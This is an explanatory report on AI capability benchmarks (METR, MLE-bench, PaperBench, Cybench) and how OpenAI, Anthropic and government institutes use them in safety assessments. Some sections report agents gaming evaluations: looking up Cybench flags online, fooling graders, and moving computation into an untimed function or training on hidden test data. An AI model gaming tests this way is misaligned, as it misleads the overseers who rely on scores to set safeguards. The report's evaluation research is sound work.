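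On the new tasks, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a person about a week, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The longer tasks restore some headroom, but they also make METR more dependent on estimated human times. Timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive, and METR already had to estimate the times for most of its eight-hour tasks.

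OpenAI's figures for its own research give a very different impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's scale, that would suggest a 50% horizon of around three hours or less. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such data as proof that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

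The two results can both be right because they concern different work. METR's tasks mostly come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's job at OpenAI may depend on an earlier conversation or on knowing how a particular system behaves. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single horizon, whether a week or three hours, hides differences of that size. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks also rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, which suggests that progress is not limited to benchmarks.

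## MLE-bench and PaperBench, two OpenAI tests of machine-learning work

Unlike METR, OpenAI sells models as well as testing them. It published MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025, and eight people worked on both suites. OpenAI has used them as evidence about whether its own models could automate AI research. In both papers, it also suggested the suite as a measure for the safety policies of its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

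### Kaggle competitions as tasks

In a Kaggle competition, an organisation posts a dataset and a prediction problem, such as how quickly an mRNA vaccine breaks down. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* by taking 5,673 finished competitions, removing those run by the site's users, and picking 75 of the remaining 586 by hand. They judged that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could reach a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the 75, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

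The agent gets the competition's description and data, a computer with one graphics chip, and 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. Grading that file requires the right answers, which Kaggle often keeps secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually by holding back a tenth of the public training data, and gave the agent the rest. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets so they could compare agents with the people who had entered the original competition.

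An agent wins a medal if its score would have won one on Kaggle's final leaderboard. To win at least a bronze, it must finish in the top 40% in a competition with 200 teams, in the top 100 with 500 teams, or in the top 10% with 1,000 or more. The headline score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions, so a score of 100% would be extraordinary.

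In 2024 the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by a factor of up to eleven, while replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE roughly doubled it. The general-purpose agents tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they had a whole day.

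*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can perform very differently with different scaffolds. A low MLE-bench score from a single scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the work.

### Why public winning solutions matter

Winners of Kaggle competitions often explain how they won, and many entrants publish their code. A model trained on this material may have already learned which methods work on a dataset. The medal cut-offs come from the scores of people who started without that knowledge and had weeks or months to acquire it. A model could therefore win medals in old competitions and still do badly in a new one.

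The rebuilt test sets create another leak because their answers come from public data. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to fill in predictions from their own knowledge and require them to train a separate model to make the predictions.

The team made three checks for copying and contamination:

- It compared the code of every medal-winning submission with the 50 top public solutions to the same competition and found no plagiarism.
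- It measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, using the probability the model gave to each successive word. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. Greater familiarity did not go with better scores.
- It rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise which competition they came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

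These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but the rewriting experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Rewriting the competition descriptions could have lowered GPT-4o's medal rate by about two percentage points, or a quarter of its medals, without the team being able to detect it. GPT-4o could also have recognized a competition from its data files. Later models may remember more and make better use of what they remember. Chan and colleagues did not guarantee that their findings would hold for those models, and they suggested adding new competitions regularly.

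Each MLE-bench competition has a clear problem, clean data and a score to improve, and Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research may have none of these. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival suite, objects that MLE-bench emphasizes managing data and formatting submissions and may neglect a deeper understanding of machine learning. That criticism is fair if the test is meant to show whether a model could be a scientist. It matters less for OpenAI's High threshold, which describes a research engineer, because engineers spend much of their time on this kind of work.

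### Twenty papers to reproduce

PaperBench's tasks are closer to current research. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for special presentation. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code needed to repeat the experiments. It may use the internet but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. In 10 of the team's 646 runs, an agent broke this rule and scored zero.

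The agent must also supply a script that runs everything. The evaluator runs this script on a fresh computer and can then tell real results from numbers the agent copied out of the paper.

Each paper has a rubric, a list of requirements that one of its original authors helped write over several weeks. The agent does not see the rubric. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements that a judge marks as pass or fail. Some are about whether a piece of code looks correct, some about whether it ran, and some about whether the result matches the paper. The requirements are the leaves of a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

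Here is a small invented rubric for a paper that proposes a new training method and compares it with an older one:

| Branch and its weight | Requirement | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (2) | The code is correct | 1 | pass |
| New method (2) | The training run finished | 1 | pass |
| New method (2) | The accuracy matches the paper | 2 | fail |
| Comparison (1) | The code for the older method is correct | 1 | pass |
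| Comparison (1) | The comparison ran | 1 | fail |
| Comparison (1) | The new method wins, as in the paper | 2 | fail |

The first branch scores (1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 50%, and the second scores 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. The first branch has twice the weight of the second, so the paper's score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 25%) ÷ 3, or about 42%.

This agent scores 42% without reproducing either of the paper's results. Starace and colleagues deliberately give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as models improve, but this means a score is not the percentage of findings reproduced.

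The team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the judge grades only the code requirements. The agent in the example would score 100% on it. In the team's tests of o1, scores on the two versions were weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

An agent's overall score is its average over the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues argue that the small number of papers is misleading, because PaperBench checks 8,316 separate requirements. But those requirements are not independent, since an agent that gets a paper's main method wrong will fail every result that depends on it. PaperBench is therefore closer to a sample of 20 than to one of 8,316 for predicting how an agent would do on other papers.

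### A language model as the judge

A human expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI used one of its own models, o3-mini, as the judge. The judge grades each requirement separately. It is given the paper, the rubric and, if the agent's code is too long to read in full, the ten files it ranks as most relevant.

To test the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human graders on 83% of requirements. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements, was also 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scored 0.49. Using the larger model o1 as the judge raised the F1 score only to 0.84 but increased the cost of grading an attempt from $66 to $830.

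Some of the judge's mistakes cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but they can still shift the average. If the judge is wrong 17% of the time about both met and unmet requirements, an attempt that deserves 20% will score about 30%, one that deserves 80% will score about 70%, and a perfect one will score 83%. As with SWE-bench Pro's graders, these errors raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions written to fool it, leaving that to later work.

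In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they met a problem they could not solve. A scaffold that did not let them stop early raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%, putting o1 ahead.

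Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning provided PaperBench's human baseline. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The participants could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so this is a baseline for experts with AI help. A model could match their 48-hour result with a score far below 100%.

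### The evidence in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI used both suites for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its later system cards describe shortened versions, with 30 MLE-bench competitions that have less than 50 gigabytes of data each and 10 PaperBench papers that need less than 10 gigabytes each. The data limits made the tests cheaper to run but less like the work of training large models. OpenAI's scores on the shortened versions cannot be compared directly with scores on the full suites.

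The table shows which tests OpenAI used to assess self-improvement from late 2025. OpenAI judged every model from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra to be below the High threshold.

| Model | MLE-bench | PaperBench | Other tests run by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | 30 competitions | 10 papers | SWE-Lancer, OpenAI PRs, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 30 competitions | 10 papers | OpenAI PRs, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
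| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | no | no | Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 30 competitions | no | Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 30 competitions | no | Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, research debugging |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | revised, 72 problems | no | Research debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite |

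OpenAI ruled out the High level for GPT-5.2-Codex based on two public tests, MLE-bench and PaperBench, and two internal ones. The model scored higher on PaperBench than any previous OpenAI model, but lower on MLE-bench than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had last used SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Two months later, OpenAI left out both public suites and used only two internal tests to rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. In Monorepo-Bench, a model must make the kinds of changes that programmers have made to a large internal code collection. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it must find the causes of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI gives no reason in the system card for leaving out the public suites.

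OpenAI used MLE-bench again in March to test GPT-5.4 Thinking, and said that infrastructure problems had prevented it from reporting a score for GPT-5.3-Codex. Those problems may explain why MLE-bench was missing in February. OpenAI did not bring back PaperBench. For the next model, GPT-5.5, it added the research debugging test, on which the model's median score was 50.5%.

In July 2026, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the two internal tests it had relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex. Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated. A review of OpenAI-Proof Q&A had found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret.

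The second flaw is more serious for a test used to rule out a capability. By March, the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A was only 8.33%, which seemed strong evidence that the models could not do a research engineer's job. But the test itself caused some of those failures. OpenAI's verdicts were probably still right, since it later used a different set of tests and judged the more capable GPT-6 Astra to be below High. Still, the flawed test had appeared in the system card of every model in the table before GPT-5.6.

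### The revised tests of 2026

MLE-bench Revised keeps the most informative of the original competitions and replaces others with problems from 2025 and 2026. Newer problems reduce the risk that a model has read the winning solutions. Agents can now see test-set scores for up to three trial submissions, whereas in the original they could check only whether a submission was valid.

The scoring has changed even more. OpenAI first uses an AI system with extra computing power to produce a range of good solutions, then ranks the tested model's solution among them. This replaces the original medals' comparison with people, so the new score is harder to relate to a threshold defined by a human engineer. OpenAI considers the revised suite more informative than the original, but also closer to saturation.

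Two of the other new tests have clearer reference points. In NanoGPT, the score is the share of training time that the agent removes, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours to improve a basic open-source model. The agent scores 100% if its version matches the model makers' own instruction-tuned version. Because scores are capped at 100%, the test cannot measure how far an agent has surpassed the makers.

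OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra often relied on a narrow set of strategies in PostTrainBench Lite. It also cautioned that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run training at the scale of the largest models.

OpenAI does not run these tests for every release. When it updated two of the GPT-5.6 models in August, it skipped the tests because Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version, which was below High (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). An error in the July result would therefore have carried over to the August models.

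In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the research debugging test, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. This was below the indicative threshold for High. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so if the threshold were 80%, for example, one more solved bug would have taken the model past it. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High. By then OpenAI was also measuring how much its agents sped up its own research.

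### Use by other researchers

Among the safety assessments compared earlier, only OpenAI's used either benchmark. Academic researchers use them more widely. *AutoMLGen* (2025) describes MLE-bench as the usual way to evaluate machine-learning engineering agents. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports training models on similar artificial tasks. Such training is a reasonable way to build a better engineering agent, but it may raise scores on Kaggle problems faster than it improves general research ability.

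*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small part of PaperBench Code-Dev, with o3-mini as the judge. It stopped each agent after an hour because the agents in OpenAI's original study had gained little from more time. This saved money, but it held later models to a time limit based on a weakness of earlier ones. In a safety assessment, the same limit could hide what a newer model can do in a day.

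A recent test outside OpenAI suggests that models have become much better at reproducing papers. In ReproBAIT, a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. In results OpenAI published in September, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse requests reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. These figures are not comparable with PaperBench scores, because ReproBAIT scores are based on how well the rebuilt models work, with no credit for unfinished steps.

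### When a developer writes its own test

OpenAI has conflicting interests in these scores. High scores help it advertise a model, but low scores help it avoid the extra safeguards that come with the High threshold. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would benefit from a test that was too hard or had problems nobody could solve.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed either suite to favour itself, and a competitor's model came top in the first PaperBench results. An unintended bias is more plausible. Starace and colleagues suspected that the prompts in their second scaffold suited OpenAI's reasoning models better than Claude. Anyone who runs PaperBench with that scaffold inherits any such bias, along with OpenAI's views on which tasks matter and how much credit each step deserves.

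The developer also decides when to stop using a test. OpenAI dropped PaperBench from its system cards immediately after a model set a new record on it. Cost may have been the reason, since in 2025 a full run with o1 cost about $8,000, plus $1,300 for grading. But without an explanation or further scores, outsiders can't tell whether the test had become too expensive, too easy or unreliable.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it published both suites, so anyone can look for faults. Outsiders have done so in *FML-bench* and the work on scaffolds, and public tasks also made it possible to audit SWE-bench Pro. Repeating a whole evaluation is harder, because one attempt at every MLE-bench competition takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours.

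Publication also makes contamination more likely. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues thought this might inflate the scores of future models. OpenAI kept some other papers private for its own use, so only OpenAI can compare scores on the private and public papers, which could reveal contamination.

This defence doesn't apply to the internal tests that have taken over much of PaperBench's role. Outsiders can't inspect the 41 research bugs or run KernelGen 1P, which requires OpenAI's own hardware. They also couldn't have discovered that OpenAI-Proof Q&A contained unsolvable problems, so they had to wait for OpenAI to find and report the fault.

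## Cybench, public hacking challenges used by companies and governments

Anyone can download Cybench's challenges and their solutions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) presented the benchmark as a hacking test that outsiders could run, unlike the tests that OpenAI and the British institute were using at the time. Anthropic, xAI and the American institute have since used it.

### Forty puzzles with a hidden string

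In a capture-the-flag competition, teams of hackers search for a flag, a secret string of characters that the organisers have hidden in a program, file or website. To reach it, a team must find and exploit a weakness. Cybench's 40 challenges come from four competitions for professionals held between 2022 and 2024. They cover six kinds of work, including cryptography, web security and working out what a program does without its source code.

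In one challenge, MOTP, a website asks for one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of the site's code, which reveals a username and password and contains a mistake that lets a hacker get past the one-time passwords. The copy has only a dummy flag, so the agent must use both weaknesses against the running website to get the real one.

The agent passes if the correct flag, a specific string, appears in its answer or in the output of its commands. Any method that reaches the flag will pass, which avoids the main fault of SWE-bench's unit tests. But a match doesn't show how the agent got the flag.

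Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each challenge, which they run automatically to confirm that the challenge still works. They also split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details, so that evaluators can give partial credit. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% of these questions, but it solved only 17.5% of the challenges when it attempted them without the questions.

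### The fastest team as a measure of difficulty

Cybench rates a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the competition had been running when a team first solved it. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, and they predicted the first results well. The eight models Zhang and colleagues tested solved, between them, eight of the 11 challenges with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less. No model solved any of the other 29 without help.

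An 11-minute first solve time is the fastest team's time, and most teams would take longer. The clock also runs while teams work on other challenges, so a challenge that nobody tries early can look harder than it is. For one of the four competitions, the times come only from the top eight teams. First solve times are therefore useful for ranking the challenges, but they are not comparable with the human times METR uses for its time horizons.

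### Why a hacking test appears in assessments of autonomy

A hacking challenge shows whether an agent can plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over many steps without help. A model might also need hacking skills to act against its developers' wishes, for instance to break out of the computer on which they are testing it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats the results of outside hacking tests as relevant to autonomy as well as cybersecurity.

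Cybench scores are much weaker evidence about research automation. Many good research engineers would fail most of the challenges, so a model that fails them might still be able to replace an engineer. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 list Cybench with the hacking tests, separately from the tests of AI research.

US AISI's results for o1 show that a better score on hacking challenges does not always come with better performance on machine-learning research tasks. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best earlier model solved 35%. On US AISI's machine-learning tasks, where 100% stands for the best human result, o1 scored 48% and the best earlier model scored 49%.

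UK AISI also tested software and AI development separately, with 14 groups of tasks. It adapted just over half of these from METR, according to US AISI and UK AISI. One of them, removing duplicates from a dataset, resembles the METR task that Anthropic used in 2025. The institute's tests were therefore less independent of other assessors' than its use of private tasks might suggest.

### From 17.5% to saturation

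Part of the early rise in scores came from better testing. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt of up to 15 steps at each challenge, and it solved 17.5%. The American institute fixed some of the challenges and tested the same version of the model with its own agent, allowing up to 100 steps, and the model solved 25.3% on average. When the institute counted only solutions found within 15 steps, every model's score fell significantly.

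The institute also reported the share of challenges that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 (32.5%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). US AISI and UK AISI treated this difference as smaller than the measurement error. None of the four models solved any of the 16 challenges with a first solve time above 75 minutes, so Cybench could still measure substantial improvement.

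Little of that room was left a year later. The later scores in the table come from *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

| Model | Tester | Challenges | Average share solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | American institute | 40 | 25.3% |
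| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | American institute | 40 | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | 100% |

Anthropic left out five challenges because of limits in its test infrastructure. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full suite. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model "has saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Cybench as no longer informative enough about the abilities of leading models.

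Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench, so the benchmark could not distinguish them. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known weaknesses, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI adds that some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were comparing the two on nearly saturated tests.

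Some of the rise in Cybench scores may reflect contamination, meaning that the challenges were in the models' training data. In 2024, nearly half of the challenges were too recent to be in the training data of most of the models tested, but by 2026 all of them had been public for about two years or more. When the British institute compared public and private challenges in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the private ones. Contamination would cause such a gap, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

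### CAISI's search for cheating

Solution lookup is another possible explanation for high scores, and evaluators can look for it in the records of what an agent did. CAISI used language models to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people then checked every success that the software flagged. Hamin and Edelman give the share of all transcripts in which an agent passed by cheating:

| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts, at least |
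|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looking up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fooling the grader | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench | Fooling the grader | 4.8% |

These percentages represent very few cases. According to CAISI, the Cybench figure comes from four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up the answers to two tasks and o4-mini gamed the grader on five. CAISI ran each of five models once on 498 tasks, so o4-mini gamed the grader in 1% of its runs, five times the rate across all five models. An average across models can therefore hide a significant problem in the model being assessed.

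Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania audited public transcripts and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or about 3.4%. CAISI's 0.3% also counts failed runs, so the two rates are not directly comparable. CAISI found four cases, which at 0.3% implies roughly 1,300 transcripts. If, for example, a third of those runs succeeded, cheating would account for about 0.9% of CAISI's successes. The remaining gap could come from differences in the models, the rules about internet access or the way cheating was identified.

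### Why the rates differ

Cybench's grader is hard to fool because the agent must submit a string, called a flag, that it can't easily guess. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. An agent can still pass by looking up the flag, since competitors often publish their solutions.

In CVE-Bench, the agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a server's software, and the grader checks whether the attack had a specified effect on the server. Agents sometimes produced that effect without using the flaw. CAISI's version has only 15 tasks, so loopholes in a few of them could produce a high rate of these unintended solutions, especially since several models found the same loopholes.

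Keeping tasks private does not close such loopholes, because an agent can find them while working on the task. The rate was far higher on the internal CVE-Bench than on either fully public suite, although the internal version was only partly private. It combined public tasks with CAISI's own, and CAISI does not say which had the loopholes. Publication helped to improve this partly private test, because the makers of the public version later repaired several loopholes and CAISI planned to adopt their changes.

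All of CAISI's rates are lower bounds. People confirmed the cases that the software flagged, but the software may have missed others. The rates also exclude unsuccessful attempts to cheat, which were much more common. A search for online lookups would not catch a model that remembered a published solution from its training. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one Cybench flag in a file that agents could read.

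Some of the models may not have known that looking up answers was against the rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its earlier Cybench instructions did not forbid it. The score is equally misleading whether or not the rule was stated, but the behaviour is weaker evidence of dishonesty if it wasn't.

Neither audit suggests that lookup caused most of the rise in Cybench scores. If a model scored 60% and 3.4% of its successes came from cheating, its score without them would be about 58%. CAISI's audit did not include the later Claude models that scored 100%, so it cannot rule out a larger effect on their results. On the available evidence, Cybench stopped being useful mainly because models could solve nearly all of it.

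The low rate does not carry over to other public tests. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and models' scores fell by about 15%.

### What the assessors use instead

Google DeepMind works with an outside company on challenges based on the skills needed in major cyberattacks. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the first set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The model found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts and judged that it could probably have solved both properly, so they took the cautious approach for a safety test and counted both as successes.

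Google DeepMind then used a new set of 13 challenges, each requiring a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical threshold. Epoch AI identifies this set as CyScenarioBench, a private test from Irregular that the public cannot inspect, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the other developers with results on it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 later completed 36.7% of its runs, so at least some of the tasks are possible.

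Private hacking tests can run out of difficult tasks, just as public ones do. UK AISI has made its tests steadily harder since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still saturated the tasks the institute uses to calculate its own time horizons for hacking, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

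Epoch AI reports that the hacking challenges OpenAI has since retired came from NYU CTF Bench. Zhang and colleagues trace that whole collection to CSAW, a competition organised by students at New York University. The British institute also took its 15 public challenges from CSAW, so OpenAI and the institute may have used some of the same tasks under different names, although neither used Cybench.

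A larger public suite did not stay useful much longer than Cybench. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real security flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and must exploit that flaw to crash the program. A year later, Epoch AI considered the suite essentially saturated, even though the best scores were below 100%. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the instructions do not make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw does not count.

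Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the four public suites that OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies therefore share more public hacking tests than they did in 2025. The suites also overlap, since all 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and ExploitGym includes V8 flaws too.

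## Claude Mythos Preview and judgement after the tests were saturated

Anthropic wrote its own tests of AI research, and its models saturated them almost as quickly as they had saturated Cybench. In April 2026 the company had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had crossed its threshold for automated research and development. It decided that the model had not, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this decision on its employees' experience with the model, a trend in benchmark scores and an argument about what had caused the trend, rather than on the results of its own tests. Anthropic withheld the model from general release for a different reason, its hacking ability.

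### Research tasks with marks in human hours

For some of its research tasks, Anthropic has estimated how good a result a skilled person would reach in a given number of hours. A model that fell short of these marks probably lacked abilities it would need to speed up research greatly. Three tasks have a mark for 40 hours of work:

| Task and measure | 40-hour mark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
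|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip code: best speed-up | 300 times | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Forecasting: error on the hard version | below 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Compiler: share of complex tests passed | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview passed two of these marks and missed the one for building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It also passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave evidence that the model's abilities fell below the threshold. The compiler result does not change this, because AI researchers rarely need to write a compiler, and a model that can't write a good one could still greatly speed up their work.

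Whether a model reached the marks also depended on elicitation. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 made the chip code 190 times faster, just below the eight-hour mark of 200. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code 427 times faster and passed the 40-hour mark. An evaluator who ran only the standard scaffold could have ruled out an ability that the model had.

Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on these tasks. When asked to speed up language model training, it moved the computation into a function that was not timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the attempts that its checks flagged, and people reviewed all the top-scoring ones. Writing the tasks in-house had kept their answers off the internet, but it had not made the graders harder to exploit or kept the tasks useful for longer.

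### What employees made of the model

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how a model's abilities affect its risk assessment, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to this. The officer relied on conversations with employees and on watching how their research was going. Anthropic admits that these grounds are hard to show to outsiders, because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

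Anthropic published three of the model's failures to illustrate the grounds for its judgement. In the first, an employee asked for a tutorial on chip programming, told the model twice to check its facts, and still found errors. In the second, the model gave two confident but contradictory accounts of how Anthropic's own programming interface behaves, when a single trial request would have shown which was right. In the third, it had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time while noting that the stable median was about 7.58. Gemini 3 Pro had similarly rerun the scorer on RE-Bench.

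These are serious faults in a researcher. But Anthropic found the examples by searching employees' reports of problems with Claude, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. They are also better evidence about whether Claude can replace people than about whether it can help them, because an assistant that makes careless errors can still save a team a lot of time if the team catches them.

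Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such follow-up should also include the people who said no, because questioning only those who said yes can only lower the numbers.

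METR has criticised this kind of evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company-wide assessment that the April decision updated. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the internal test suites and the survey.

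METR (2026) ran its own survey on AI use and described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be almost impossible to study.

The best evidence from outside Anthropic in April came from a partner that gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem. The problem and its solution were unpublished, so the answer could not have leaked to the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated, from people's work on a simpler version of the problem, that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement those four.

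However, this was a single problem with a clear goal and quick feedback, which suits AI better than most research. The testers also saw the model misjudge the quality of its ideas and draw conclusions too confidently. They had little time and could run few experiments, so they considered the result a lower bound. If anything, the result should have made Anthropic less sure of its verdict.

### An index of hundreds of benchmarks

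The other way to cross the threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace. To look for one, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions on one scale. Here the models take the test and each benchmark acts as a question. In a common form of the method:

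expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Fitting these values to all the known scores together makes it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other results link them.

The method's estimates become less precise as models approach the top score on its benchmarks. If *a* is 1, a model's estimated ability rises by 0.04 when its score on a benchmark goes from 50% to 51%, but by 0.70 when it goes from 98% to 99%. The second difference could come from one mislabelled answer. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its AECI score had wide error bars.

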